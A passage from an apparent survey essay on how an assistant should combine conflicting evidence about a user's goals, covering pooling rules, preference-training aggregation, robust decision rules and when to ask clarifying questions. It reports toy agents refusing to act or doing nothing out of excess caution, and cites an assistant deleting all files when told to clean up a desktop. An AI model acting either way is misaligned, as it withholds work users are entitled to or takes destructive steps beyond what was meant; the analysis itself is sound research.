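Because its weights sum to one, geometric pooling counts the shared evidence once, however many sources rely on it. It satisfies external Bayesianity for the same reason. Dietrich and List therefore recommend geometric pooling for sources based on different interpretations of the same information, and multiplicative pooling for sources based on separate information.

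This argument would apply to two rival interpretations of the same bookings, but not to Alice's bookings and messages, which are separate information. When the assistant pools them geometrically anyway, it discards half of the evidence from each. The odds on low fares are then 3 to 2, the square root of the 9 to 4 that multiplication gives.

Averaging also protects against duplicate sources. *Fusion* systems and language-model pipelines can easily run near-copies of one program. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists as a desired condition that the pool stay the same when a source is split into identical copies that share its weight. Both averages meet this condition, but multiplication does not, because it counts every copy in full.

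### What each average minimises

Another way to choose a compromise is to find the distribution closest to all the sources at once. Kullback–Leibler divergence is a natural measure of closeness, but it is not symmetric, and its two directions lead to different pooling rules.

Write Q for the candidate pool, A for the linear pool and G for the geometric pool. Measuring from each source to the pool gives

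Σ wₖ · KL(Pₖ, Q) = constant − Σ A(g) · log Q(g)

where the first sum runs over sources and the last over goals. The right-hand side is smallest when Q equals A. Measuring from the pool to each source gives

Σ wₖ · KL(Q, Pₖ) = KL(Q, G) − log Z

where Z is the sum of the weighted geometric averages before rescaling. Z does not depend on Q, so the minimum is at Q = G.

KL(Pₖ, Q) becomes very large if the pool gives almost no probability to a goal that is likely under source k, so linear pooling keeps some probability on each source's most likely goal. KL(Q, Pₖ) becomes very large if the pool gives substantial probability to a goal that is almost impossible under source k, so geometric pooling moves towards goals that no source rules out. In Alice's case, linear pooling therefore ranked the two conflicting goals highest, while geometric pooling favoured low fares and no night flights.

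Given these derivations, the choice of pooling rule depends on which divergence is right. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2018) shows that squared distance also leads to linear pooling. Pettigrew compares such results to booster rockets because they extend an existing argument for a rule or for a measure of distance but establish nothing by themselves.

Matching the pooling rule to the correction method is useful when a source's probabilities don't sum to one, which can happen if a program answers each question separately. In Pettigrew's example, one expert gives a claim 0.5 and its negation 0.1, while another gives them 0.2 and 0.6. With a weight of 0.4 on the first expert, linear pooling followed by proportional rescaling gives the claim 0.44, but rescaling before pooling gives it 0.48. Geometric pooling with the same rescaling gives 0.50 in either order. Linear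 pooling also gives the same result in either order, 0.46, if the correction adds an equal amount to both probabilities instead of rescaling them.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) connects the choice of average to how a client scores forecasts. Suppose a client pays a forecaster the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, and the forecaster has promised each source its weight times what its own report would have earned. On Alice's fares, reporting the geometric pool of 0.60 earns a profit of 0.35 whether or not she wants low fares, and any other report earns less in one of the two cases. If the client uses a quadratic score, the linear pool of 0.55 has the same property. Lowering the probability of the true answer from 0.01 to 0.001 changes the logarithmic score a lot but barely changes the quadratic score.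 So the choice of average depends partly on how much worse it is to be almost certain and wrong than fairly confident and wrong.

### Gaussian beliefs and covariance intersection

The two rules give very different results in the earlier example, where Alice's words and bookings led to Gaussian beliefs with means of −5 and +5 and a variance of 1 each. Multiplying those beliefs produced a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/2.

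The geometric pool of two Gaussians is also a Gaussian, and the inverse of its variance is the weighted average of the sources' inverse variances. Here its variance is 1 and its mean is 0. The linear pool has peaks at −5 and +5. Its mean is also 0, but its variance is the average of the two variances plus the variance of the means, 1 + 25 = 26.

Geometric pooling therefore has the same flaw that critics find in multiplication. It puts about 95% of the probability between −2 and 2, where each source put only about 0.1%. Linear pooling keeps both answers as separate peaks. But under either rule, an assistant that simply maximises expected reward would use the mean and treat Alice as indifferent to night flights. The two peaks make a difference only if the assistant can act on its uncertainty, for example by asking her.

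Engineers use geometric pooling, under the name covariance intersection, to combine estimates from sensors whose errors may be correlated to an unknown degree. If two estimates each have an error variance of 1 and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average has an error variance of (1 + ρ)/2. This is 1/2 when ρ is 0, as multiplication gives, and rises to 1 when ρ is 1, because the second sensor then adds nothing. Covariance intersection gives the wider Gaussian, with a variance of 1 whatever ρ is, so it never understates the error.

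Koliander and colleagues explain that users typically choose the weights that minimize the pooled uncertainty. Suppose the bookings measure Alice's concern for fares with variance 1 and her dislike of nights with variance 9, while the instructions measure them with variances 9 and 1. Equal weights are then best and give a variance of 1.8 on both, compared with 0.9 under multiplication. With only one unknown, this method puts all the weight on the source with the smaller variance and becomes the expert rule.

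Covariance intersection protects against unknown correlation, but it assumes each source's stated variance is correct, so it can't fix a wrong model of one of the sources. Correlation can't explain the gap of 10 between Alice's words and her bookings. Even if the two errors were perfectly negatively correlated, the gap would have a standard deviation of 2, so a gap of 10 would be five standard deviations.

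### Agreement and vetoes

Linear pooling never gains confidence from agreement, because the pooled probability of an event always lies between the sources' lowest and highest probabilities. For the climate panel, it stayed at 0.9 however many experts joined. Geometric pooling also stays at 0.9 in that case, as must any rule that preserves unanimity. A defender of averaging can say that underconfidence is the safer error when nobody knows how much evidence the sources share, although it may lead an assistant to keep asking questions Alice has already answered.

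If any source gives a goal a probability of zero, geometric pooling does too, whatever the other sources say. A bookings program that assumes people never make mistakes could produce such a zero from one careless booking, and no number of complaints from Alice would then raise it. A tiny probability has almost the same effect. If the bookings give the goal one chance in a million and the instructions give it 0.99, geometric pooling returns 0.01 and linear pooling returns 0.495. If every goal gets a zero from some source, the geometric pool is undefined, so Dietrich and List restrict the rule to sources that give every possibility a positive probability. Multiplication has the same problem and needs the same restriction.

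Koliander and colleagues describe the trade-off in radar-style tracking, where several sensors look for an unknown number of targets. Geometric pooling is more sensitive to missed detections, since one sensor that fails to see a target can remove it from the pool. Linear pooling is more sensitive to clutter, since one sensor's false alarm survives. There is a family of rules in between:

P(g) = k · [w₁ · P₁(g)^α + w₂ · P₂(g)^α]^(1/α)

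At α = 1 this is linear pooling, and as α approaches 0 it becomes geometric pooling. For any α above 0, a zero from one source no longer forces the pooled probability to zero. In the one-in-a-million example, α = 0.5 gives 0.45.

A veto can also be useful. Suppose Alice writes that a medical condition now rules out night flights, so the instructions give zero probability to her being fine with them. Linear pooling would raise that probability back to 0.4 because of her old bookings. The pooling formula treats a zero the same way whether it comes from a bad model or from a fact that settles the matter, though the zero is a defect only in the first case.

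### Pooling many people's opinions in preference training

The rankings used to train language models usually come from many people. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) describes the usual practice, in which raters say which of two responses is better and by how much, developers reduce these graded answers to a win, a loss or sometimes a tie, and training proceeds as if it averaged the results.

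Fitting one reward model to all the raters' comparisons by maximum likelihood minimises the divergence from the raters to the model, and the linear pool achieves that minimum. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models each rater as having their own reward function and choosing by the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose one rater scores response A four points above B and another is indifferent. They choose A with probabilities 0.98 and 0.5. The linear pool is 0.74, which corresponds to a gap of about one point. The geometric pool is 0.88, which corresponds to a gap of two points, the average of the raters' gaps.

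Linear averages may also fail to match any reward function. If the first rater also scores B four points above C, and the second remains indifferent, the averages are 0.74 for A over B, 0.74 for B over C and 0.75 for A over C. A reward function that fits the first two would give 0.89 for the third.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, make the choice of pooling rule explicit. Each rater gives a probability to every candidate response, as a measure of how much they like it, and the system pools these with equal weights using the α family above. Park and colleagues prove that, if the raters choose by the Boltzmann formula and their rewards share a lower bound, pooling the probabilities is equivalent to combining the raters' rewards r₁ to r_N as

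(1/α) · log[(exp(α · r₁) + … + exp(α · r_N)) / N]

As α approaches 0, this becomes the average reward. As α falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the lowest reward that any rater gives. These opinions don't reflect a single true goal, and choosing α means choosing how to weigh some people's wishes against others'. The procedural arguments about fairness apply to this choice.

Their training method, POP-DPO, picks the preferred response at random using the pooled probabilities, then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The main experiments, on summaries of Reddit posts, test personalised reward models and show sample outputs for several ways of combining rewards. They don't test POP-DPO, so they don't show which α works best in practice.

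Raters can exploit a veto deliberately. In an example from Park and colleagues, one rater gives two responses 0.6 and 0.4, and all the others give them 0.2 and 0.8. With α at minus infinity, honest reports pool to 1/3 and 2/3. If the lone rater instead reports 13/15 and 2/15, the pool becomes 0.6 and 0.4, which is what that rater wanted. Park and colleagues propose charging each rater for the loss their report causes to the others. This makes honest reporting each rater's best strategy, but it requires somebody with the power to charge raters. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) avoids payments by estimating each rater's reward function separately and taking the median of the estimates, coordinate by coordinate. An extreme report moves a median much less than an average, and honesty is then approximately optimal for every rater.

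*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) provides some experimental support for geometric averaging. It uses labels that record how strong a preference is. Methods with weighted geometric averaging consistently beat those with linear interpolation on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless replies. But language models supplied the labels, and the method averages the trained model's output probabilities inside the training objective, so the result is only weak evidence for how to pool conflicting beliefs about a person's goal.

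The word "pooling" also has different meanings in this literature. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) classifies standard preference training as geometric pooling of the original model and the reward. In the formula for that training, however, the original model's probabilities already have an exponent of 1, so the reward's exponent brings the sum above one, which makes this multiplication by the definitions used here.

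In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) apply the axiomatic method to training itself, comparing DPO with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). NLHF looks for a policy that no rival policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, while penalizing movement away from the original model. One of their axioms, monotonicity, requires that a response's probability not fall when a rater moves it up in their ranking. They prove that DPO always satisfies monotonicity, but that NLHF violates it whenever the penalty is below a certain bound.

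## Third view: keep the disagreement open, act with care and ask

Multiplying and averaging each give the assistant one distribution over Alice's goals, and the assistant then acts on it as if the conflict were resolved. Supporters of a third view object that a conflict between confident sources is evidence that something has gone wrong. They want the assistant to become less certain about her goals, choose actions that will do tolerably well whichever source is right, and ask Alice when her answer is worth the trouble.

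Krasheninnikov and colleagues make this case with the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from language may infer with high confidence that she wants the toast, while one that learns from behaviour infers with equal confidence that she wants the cake. At least one of these inferences is wrong despite its high confidence. A perfect model of Alice would solve the problem, but they think such a model is very hard to get, so they look for a way to combine two reward functions that limits the damage when a model is wrong.

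### Four requirements for a wider belief

How wide the belief should be depends on what the assistant does with it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume that it has to act while it is still learning, since a household robot shouldn't have to find out how to paint the walls before it bakes a cake. The robot has to earn reward now, learn about its owner's goal, and avoid destroying options it may want later. The researchers derive four desiderata, or desirable properties, for the combined belief from these three tasks.

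In their flight example, the reward function from Alice's request subtracts 1 point per dollar and 9 per hour, so an hour is worth $9 to her. The function from her bookings swaps those weights, which makes an hour worth about 11 cents.

The belief should give some probability to every reward function that takes each weight from one source or the other. If each source occasionally gets a weight wrong, and the errors are independent, at least one source is probably right about any given weight. For the flights, this adds two candidates, one that counts 1 point for each dollar and each hour and one that counts 9 points for each.

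The belief should also cover the trade-offs in between. The $1 flight (9 hours) is best if Alice values an hour at less than $0.25, the $2 flight (5 hours) if she values it between $0.25 and $1.33, the $6 flight (2 hours) between $1.33 and $3, and the $9 flight (1 hour) above $3. A belief that covers every value from $0.11 to $9 keeps all four flights possible and gives the assistant a reason to ask.

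If the two sources lead to the same behaviour, the combined belief should mostly lead to it too. For example, if both reward functions make a robot wash dishes with soap, the robot doesn't need to ask about soap. The strong version of this requirement applies to each feature of the behaviour separately. The medium version applies only if the sources lead to the same behaviour in every respect, and the weak version only if all the mix-and-match reward functions also lead to that behaviour.

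Finally, the belief should be balanced, meaning that the behaviour each source recommends is about equally probable. Otherwise, a planner that tries to protect future options will protect one source's options and give up the other's.

No method can fully meet all four. The more the assistant trusts the sources where they agree, the less protection it has if they share a mistake.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

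The algorithm that Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes the behaviour that the sources recommend instead of their weights. To draw one reward function from the combined belief, it takes three steps:

1. Draw a mixing proportion b between 0 and 1 at random.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Each has probability b of coming from an agent that pursues the first source's reward function, and otherwise comes from an agent that pursues the second's.
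3. Infer the single reward function that best explains the whole set, as if one person had produced it.

Repeating these steps builds up a distribution. The inference step assumes a Boltzmann-rational person and finds a reward function that reproduces the average features of the trajectories, which for flights are the average cost and duration. Write F(r) for the average features that result from acting on reward function r. If a share b of the simulated trajectories came from r₁ and the rest from r₂, the inferred r satisfies

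F(r) = b · F(r₁) + (1 − b) · F(r₂)

The paper's first theorem is that, on average, the behaviour always lies between the behaviours that the two sources recommend. So if both sources lead to the same amount of some feature, every reward function in the distribution leads to that amount too. This is the strong version of the agreement requirement. If the random draw of b favours neither source, the distribution is also balanced.

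Another theorem bounds how badly MIRD can do. The true reward is a weighted sum of features, so the true reward for in-between behaviour lies between the true rewards for obeying each source. At worst, then, acting on a reward function from the MIRD distribution turns out as badly as obeying the worse source. Suppose Alice really loses 3 points per dollar and 2 per hour. The $1 flight then scores −21 and the $9 flight −29, and MIRD's average lies between them. But MIRD would almost never book the $2 flight, which would have scored −16.

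The flights also show a weakness in MIRD. If b is one half, MIRD needs a reward function under which the $1 flight and the $9 flight both score higher than the two in between. No reward function that penalises cost or time can do this, so the algorithm infers one that rewards higher cost and longer flights. On these four flights the behaviour is still a mixture of the sources' choices, as the theorem guarantees. But if a flight that cost $20 and took 20 hours were added, the assistant would prefer it.

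A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", simulates agents that pursue all the mix-and-match reward functions as well as the two original ones. In the flight example, this adds agents that value an hour at $1 and take the $2 flight. MIRD-IF covers the mix-and-match reward functions and the intermediate trade-offs, which MIRD does not, but it meets only the weak version of the agreement requirement. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD when the assistant must act on the belief, and MIRD-IF when it matters more that the belief includes the true reward function.

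### Cake, toast or pasta

The researchers compared MIRD and MIRD-IF with five simpler methods in a small grid-world kitchen. The agent can turn flour into dough, and dough into either cake or avocado toast. It can also turn flour directly into pasta. All of these steps are irreversible. At each step, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − λ · average of max(Q_r(s, nothing) − Q_r(s, a), 0)

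Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. Q_r is the same quantity for a reward function r drawn from the belief, and the average is over these draws. The penalty therefore measures how much an action reduces what the agent could still achieve, compared with doing nothing. Krasheninnikov and colleagues usually set λ to 1, discounted future reward by 2% per step, and repeated each test with five random seeds.

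In one test, the first source gives 3 points for cake and none for toast, the second gives 3 for toast and none for cake, and both give 1 for pasta. If each source can be wrong about each food separately, pasta may be the only one Alice likes. The agent should then save the flour. MIRD-IF did this, as did the three simpler methods that cover the mix-and-match reward functions. MIRD made dough, because neither source ever leads to pasta.

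Another test uses the same scores but reverses the desired behaviour. The researchers assume that the sources are right wherever they lead to the same behaviour. Neither source leads to pasta, so Alice must want cake or toast, and the agent should make dough, which it needs for both. MIRD now passes and MIRD-IF fails, although both methods behave as before. Which method is better depends on how the sources go wrong, which the experiment can't determine.

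This is a toy environment with two input reward functions, most of them written by hand. No people took part, and the agent never asked a question, although the chance to learn more was a main reason for keeping the belief wide.

### Keeping a set of distributions

MIRD still returns a single distribution. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a more radical option, in which pooling returns a set of probability functions. One version keeps only the sources' own distributions, so the probability that Alice wants low fares is either 0.9 or 0.2. The convex version also includes every weighted average of them, so the probability can be anything from 0.2 to 0.9. The philosopher Isaac Levi supported the convex version because he thought that every linear pool was a permissible compromise but none was uniquely rational, so a group should suspend judgement among them.

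Linear pooling is the only single-valued rule that satisfies both unanimity preservation and eventwise independence, and it satisfies external Bayesianity only if one source gets all the weight. Both set-valued rules satisfy all three axioms without favouring a source. The version that keeps only the original distributions also preserves probabilistic independence, but the convex version does not, because it contains linear pools.

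Both versions also meet an axiom called No Regrets, which requires that the pool never recommend buying or selling a bet at an expected loss under any source. For example, a bet might pay $1 if Alice wants low fares. If a source gives this a probability of P, buying the bet at a higher price u has an expected loss of u − P, and selling it at a lower price u has an expected loss of P − u. Under a linear pool of 0.55, 55 cents is a fair price for both buying and selling. But buying at that price has an expected loss of 35 cents under the instructions, and selling has the same expected loss under the bookings. Any single probability has this problem if the sources disagree. With a set, the assistant buys at 20 cents or less, sells at 90 cents or more, and refuses to trade in between.

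Elkin and Pettigrew motivate the axiom with a couple shopping for a used car. Lisa would pay $6,000 and Stan would pay $9,999. They compromise and pay $8,000, then learn from an appraiser that the car is worth at most $6,000. The example is persuasive because Lisa is right. If the car had been worth $9,500, they would have missed a bargain by refusing to pay more than $6,000, and No Regrets does not count that loss. Elkin and Pettigrew find the axiom most plausible for people who are equally good judges, or for a group that will be liable for its bad deals. Alice's bookings and messages are two records of one person, so the argument is weaker in her case.

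Another drawback is that a set has no weights, so one absurd source can stretch it almost from 0 to 1. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine an expert who knows this and submits an extreme opinion to drag the group's range in one direction. Also, as with linear pooling, agreement between sources doesn't increase confidence.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, also use sets, but their method doesn't keep the disagreement open. It treats each piece of feedback as a constraint and keeps only the reward functions that satisfy all of them. Extra feedback can only shrink the set, and conflicting feedback can empty it. For example, an hour is worth at most $0.25 to Alice if the $1 flight is her best option, and at least $3 if the $9 flight is. No value satisfies both. One of the paper's constraints allows a demonstrator to fall short of the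 best option by a fixed margin. A wide enough margin would make the two sets overlap, but somebody would have to choose the margin.

### How to act on an unresolved goal

An assistant with a wide belief still has to book a flight. The table shows each flight's score if Alice's bookings reveal her true reward function, and its score if her request does. Regret is the difference between a flight's score and the best score available under the same reward function.

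| Flight | If the bookings are right | If the request is right | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −18 | −82 | −82 | 64 |
| $2, 5 hours | −23 | −47 | −47 | 29 |
| $6, 2 hours | −56 | −24 | −56 | 38 |
| $9, 1 hour | −82 | −18 | −82 | 64 |

The maximality rule rejects an option only if another option is better under every distribution in the set. It rejects none of these flights, so it doesn't help the assistant choose. Maximin picks the option whose worst score is highest, and minimax regret picks the one whose largest regret is smallest. If the assistant has to choose one flight outright, both rules pick the $2 flight.

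Maximin and minimax regret can pick different flights, though. Suppose Alice's request came with a strong dislike of the whole trip, so that every flight scores 60 points lower under that reward function. This changes no comparison between flights and no Boltzmann probability, so her choices could not reveal it. Yet maximin switches to the $9 flight, whose worst score is now −82, compared with −84 for the $6 flight and −107 for the $2 flight. Minimax regret still picks the $2 flight, because the 60 points cancel out. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies regret to preference training by comparing a policy with the best policy under the same plausible rewards. Regret still depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling all the original scores under the request would move minimax regret's choice to the $6 flight.

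Both rules also ignore how probable each goal is. In Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, the researchers warn that planning only for the worst case can produce a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their method, BROIL, chooses a policy π that maximises

λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)]

where R is the uncertain reward function and ψ is the policy's performance under it. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average performance over the worst 1 − α of the probability. At λ = 1 the rule maximises expected reward, and at λ = 0 it considers only the bad cases.

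Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the bookings reveal Alice's goal, and sets α to 0.9. The expected score is −21.2 for the $1 flight and −24.2 for the $2 flight. The worst 10% of the probability is made up of the 5% chance that the request is right and 5% from the case where the bookings are right, so CVaR is (−82 − 18)/2 = −50 for the $1 flight and (−47 − 23)/2 = −35 for the $2 flight. BROIL books the $1 flight if λ is above 5/6 and the $2 flight if λ is below 5/6. It needs a probability for each goal, so it suits a widened distribution better than a set of goals without probabilities.

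Brown and colleagues tested the method on a factory that must decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Replacing parts is expensive, but leaving an old machine alone carries a small chance of a very large cost. The policy that maximised expected reward never replaced anything. Policies with a lower λ sometimes replaced parts, and had slightly lower expected reward but much better results in the worst 1% of cases. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous problems in which the agent does not know how its actions affect the world.

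The choice of performance measure, ψ, also matters. In another test, an agent had to cross a grid with both white and red squares after seeing a demonstration that stayed on white. Even the most cautious policy took a shortcut through a red square when ψ was the agent's own reward, but when ψ was the agent's reward minus the demonstrator's, the most cautious policy avoided red completely because the demonstrator had never gone there.

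### When a question is worth asking

If Alice's two reward functions are equally probable, the $2 flight has the best expected score, −35. If the assistant could find out which one is right, it would book the $1 or the $9 flight and score −18 either way. The answer is therefore worth 17 points. If asking would lower the score by less than that, the assistant should ask. If the assistant were 95% confident in the bookings, the answer would be worth only 3.2 points. If only the $2 flight had seats left, the answer would be worth nothing, even though it would remove all the uncertainty about her goal.

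*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a working assistant called REVOIR. A language model proposes several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each guess, the system simulates the user's answer to a possible question and scores the action it would take next. It asks only if the expected score after asking, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the expected score for acting immediately.

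The researchers tested REVOIR on household cooking tasks in which simulated users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples from other users, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. On ambiguous factual questions, methods that asked to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but asked up to 2.8 times as many questions.

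An assistant can also learn what a user wants by acting and letting the user correct it. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting the corrections, while the other methods needed more. If Alice can cancel a booking for free, the assistant may learn more easily by showing her the $2 flight than by questioning her. These tests did not include real users. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful because it leads to a better one.

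Many language models notice a conflict but don't ask about it. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 541 cases in which an assistant's stored memories of a user conflict and don't show how to resolve the conflict. In one, a written insurance policy conflicts with a verbally granted exception. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received all the relevant memories, and all five scored lowest on asking for the missing information. In the hardest cases, which concerned habits that kept changing, the models averaged about 3.5 out of 4 for reporting the memories faithfully but only about 0.7 for seeking clarification.

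Yang and colleagues argue that no fixed rule handles all these cases. Always trusting the same kind of source commits the assistant to an answer every time, and always asking withholds help that a conditional answer could give. They instead have the model first choose whether to commit, give conditional advice, ask, verify, defer or propose a reversible trial, and then write its reply. With this step, all three models they tested made recommendations that matched the evidence better, although Gemini's replies covered less of what the user needed to know. The scoring awards points for hedging and asking, so it can't show that users end up better off.

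The timing of a question also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and gave it back to the agent at different points. On one set of tasks with a missing goal, agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. This fell to 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths, the latter about the same as if they had never learned it. Information about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway. When three models from late 2025 could ask questions themselves, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming 50% of the way through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

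### The objection that caution means doing nothing

An assistant that tries to account for every possible goal may find something wrong with every action, as happened in the cooking experiment. In one test, both sources favoured making a cake, but the method that multiplied Gaussian likelihoods left about a 22% probability that Alice disliked cakes, and the agent refused to make one. In another, one source favoured toast and the other cake. The agent should have made dough and stopped, but with MIRD and MIRD-IF it sometimes did nothing. If all the simulated trajectories ended in toast, the inference step could fit them by giving dough and cake negative scores, and the agent then avoided making dough.

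Defenders of caution can reply that a good rule treats doing nothing as an action and counts the harm it does. If missing the trip would lose Alice 100 points under either reward function, booking nothing has a regret of 82, which is worse than any of the four flights. The assistant can also start with steps that serve both goals, like making dough, and ask before taking a step that serves only one. The results on timing support asking early, since an answer helps little once the agent has built on a wrong assumption.

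To tell when caution has reached its limit, Lazzati and Metelli suggest finding the action with the smallest worst-case loss and checking whether that loss is acceptable. For the flights, that loss is 29 points of regret. No decision rule can guarantee a smaller loss with the same evidence, so if 29 points is too much, the assistant needs more feedback or a weaker guarantee.

Asking Alice for more feedback may not resolve a conflict between her words and her behaviour, because her answer may be biased in the same way as her earlier statements. If she praised the toast to impress her friends, she may praise it again when the assistant asks. Suppose her answer about the flights is right only 70% of the time. With equal odds beforehand, the assistant would book the $2 or the $6 flight, and the answer would be worth 3.1 points instead of 17. The assistant may do better to ask why the sources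 conflict, for instance whether her employer chose the earlier flights. She has less reason to distort that answer, and the assistant can check it against the booking records.

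## Fourth view: let one kind of evidence overrule the others

An assistant may never find out why Alice's instructions and her bookings conflict. Supporters of a fourth view decide in advance which source to follow. The simplest version is the expert rule, which adopts the posterior from one source, such as the instructions, and ignores the other.

The expert rule satisfies more of the axioms than ordinary averages do. It preserves unanimity. It satisfies eventwise independence because the pooled probability of any event is the leading source's probability for it, and it satisfies external Bayesianity because updating the pool is the same as updating the leading source. If there are more than two possibilities, no other rule that returns a single distribution satisfies all three axioms. The expert rule also preserves independence, which no other linear, geometric or multiplicative rule does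 in every case.

The expert rule passes these tests because it copies one source's probabilities instead of combining several. But it fails individualwise Bayesianity, which only multiplicative rules satisfy. Suppose the rule follows the bookings, which put P(F), the probability that Alice wants low fares, at 0.9. Alice then writes a message that is 4 to 1 evidence against low fares. If the program that reads her messages updates on this before pooling, the pooled P(F) stays at 0.9. If the assistant updates on it after pooling, P(F) falls to 0.69. Dietrich and List remark that we would not normally want a group's probabilities to depend on one member alone.

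Ignoring a source is sometimes correct. If one program reads all of Alice's messages and another reads only a summary of them, the second adds no information, so Bayes' rule gives it no effect. But her bookings and her messages each contain information that the other lacks, so ignoring either one requires another reason, such as a strong suspicion that it is worthless or a belief that the other has authority over what the assistant does.

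### Overruling everywhere or only on some questions

A milder version uses only the leading source for the questions it covers and the other sources for the rest. Suppose Alice's instructions concern only night flights and imply that P(N), the probability that she wants to avoid them, is 0.9. Her bookings imply that P(F) is 0.9 and P(N) is 0.2. The assistant takes P(N) from the instructions and P(F) from the bookings.

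It has to do this carefully. Alice never mentioned the combination "low fares, nights are fine", so the assistant might take the probability of that goal from the bookings too, which is 0.72. But the instructions leave only 0.1 for all the goals on which nights are fine. Dietrich and List's warning that event-by-event weights can break additivity applies here as well. The assistant can avoid the problem by borrowing conditional probabilities:

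P(F and N) = P_instructions(N) · P_bookings(F | N)

and likewise for the other three goals. The table compares the result with the two expert rules, using the earlier figures for instructions that cover both questions in the first column.

| Goal | Instructions overrule everywhere | Bookings overrule everywhere | Instructions lead on nights, bookings fill in fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fares and no night flights | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
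| Low fares, nights are fine | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| No night flights, any fare | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Neither matters | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Multiplying the same evidence would give the first goal 0.62 instead of 0.81, because the bookings would still count as evidence against her disliking night flights. If the bookings had no bearing on night flights either, perhaps because her employer's site offered nothing else, both methods would give 0.81. It would also not matter which source took priority, since priority matters only on questions that both sources cover.

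It is not always obvious which questions those are. In the earlier example, Alice said "avoid night flights" when she could have asked for a low fare, and the Boltzmann formula treated that omission as evidence that she cared less about fares. If omissions count as evidence, an instruction covers everything the speaker might have mentioned and leaves hardly any gaps to fill. Gap-filling works best for people who mention only what is unusual about today's trip and expect the assistant to know the rest.

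Filling gaps in a belief also doesn't settle what to do when two wishes conflict. If only a cheap night flight and an expensive day flight remain, each has an expected score of 0.9 in the last column. A stricter version of the rule applies the priority to the options themselves. The assistant first removes every flight that breaks the instruction, then uses the bookings to choose among the rest. In this case, it would book the expensive day flight.

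### Words above behaviour

The best reason to put instructions first is that an instruction is a decision as well as a piece of evidence. When Alice tells the assistant to avoid night flights, she is deciding how she will travel, even if the assistant correctly predicts that she would rather have saved the money. She can also read her instruction and change it, whereas she may never learn that the assistant has inferred from three years of bookings that she likes night flights. And her instructions can include new information that her past behaviour can't, such as a medical condition her doctor found last week.

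Strict obedience goes wrong when an instruction poorly describes what the person wants. The traveller who asked for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington would have hated the long layover. Gap-filling does not help there, because "the cheapest" picks out a single flight and leaves no gap for past bookings to fill. If Alice asks for the shortest flight, strict priority means booking a 59-minute flight for $900 over a one-hour flight for $9. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives a more destructive example, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

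### Behaviour above words

Economists have traditionally done the reverse, ranking what people choose above what they say. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer choice that relied on what people buy and ignored what they report about their tastes. The basic requirement of this approach, called revealed preference, is that choices be consistent. If Alice once takes the cheap night flight when she could have had the expensive day flight, she must never take the expensive day flight when the cheap night flight is available. If her choices are consistent enough, some reward function reproduces them, whatever she says about herself.

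The case for putting behaviour first is that choices involve trade-offs. Alice can complain about night flights without giving anything up, but each time she takes one to save $200, she shows that a daytime departure is worth less than that to her. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, past choices were a slightly better guide to later choices overall, but not for everyone, so always putting behaviour first would serve some people worse. The experiment also scored both sources by how well they predicted behaviour, which favours behaviour if people regret some of their choices.

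People often do things they later regret. Social media companies rank posts largely by what users click and watch, and many users then scroll for longer than they meant to. Alice may regret her cake in the same way.

Behaviour can also be hard to interpret without words. The economist Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the basket but takes an apple when there are two. The guest seems to prefer nothing to an apple, and then an apple to nothing, which breaks the consistency requirement. The guest could explain that taking the last apple is rude, so the two choices were not between the same options. An assistant that ranks behaviour above words would have to treat the guest as inconsistent or mistaken.

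### What OpenAI and Anthropic put first

Developers of language models face the same choice when they decide how a model should weigh a user's request against what it has inferred about that user. They also face it when they decide whether a written description of good behaviour should take priority over the demonstrations and rankings used to train it.

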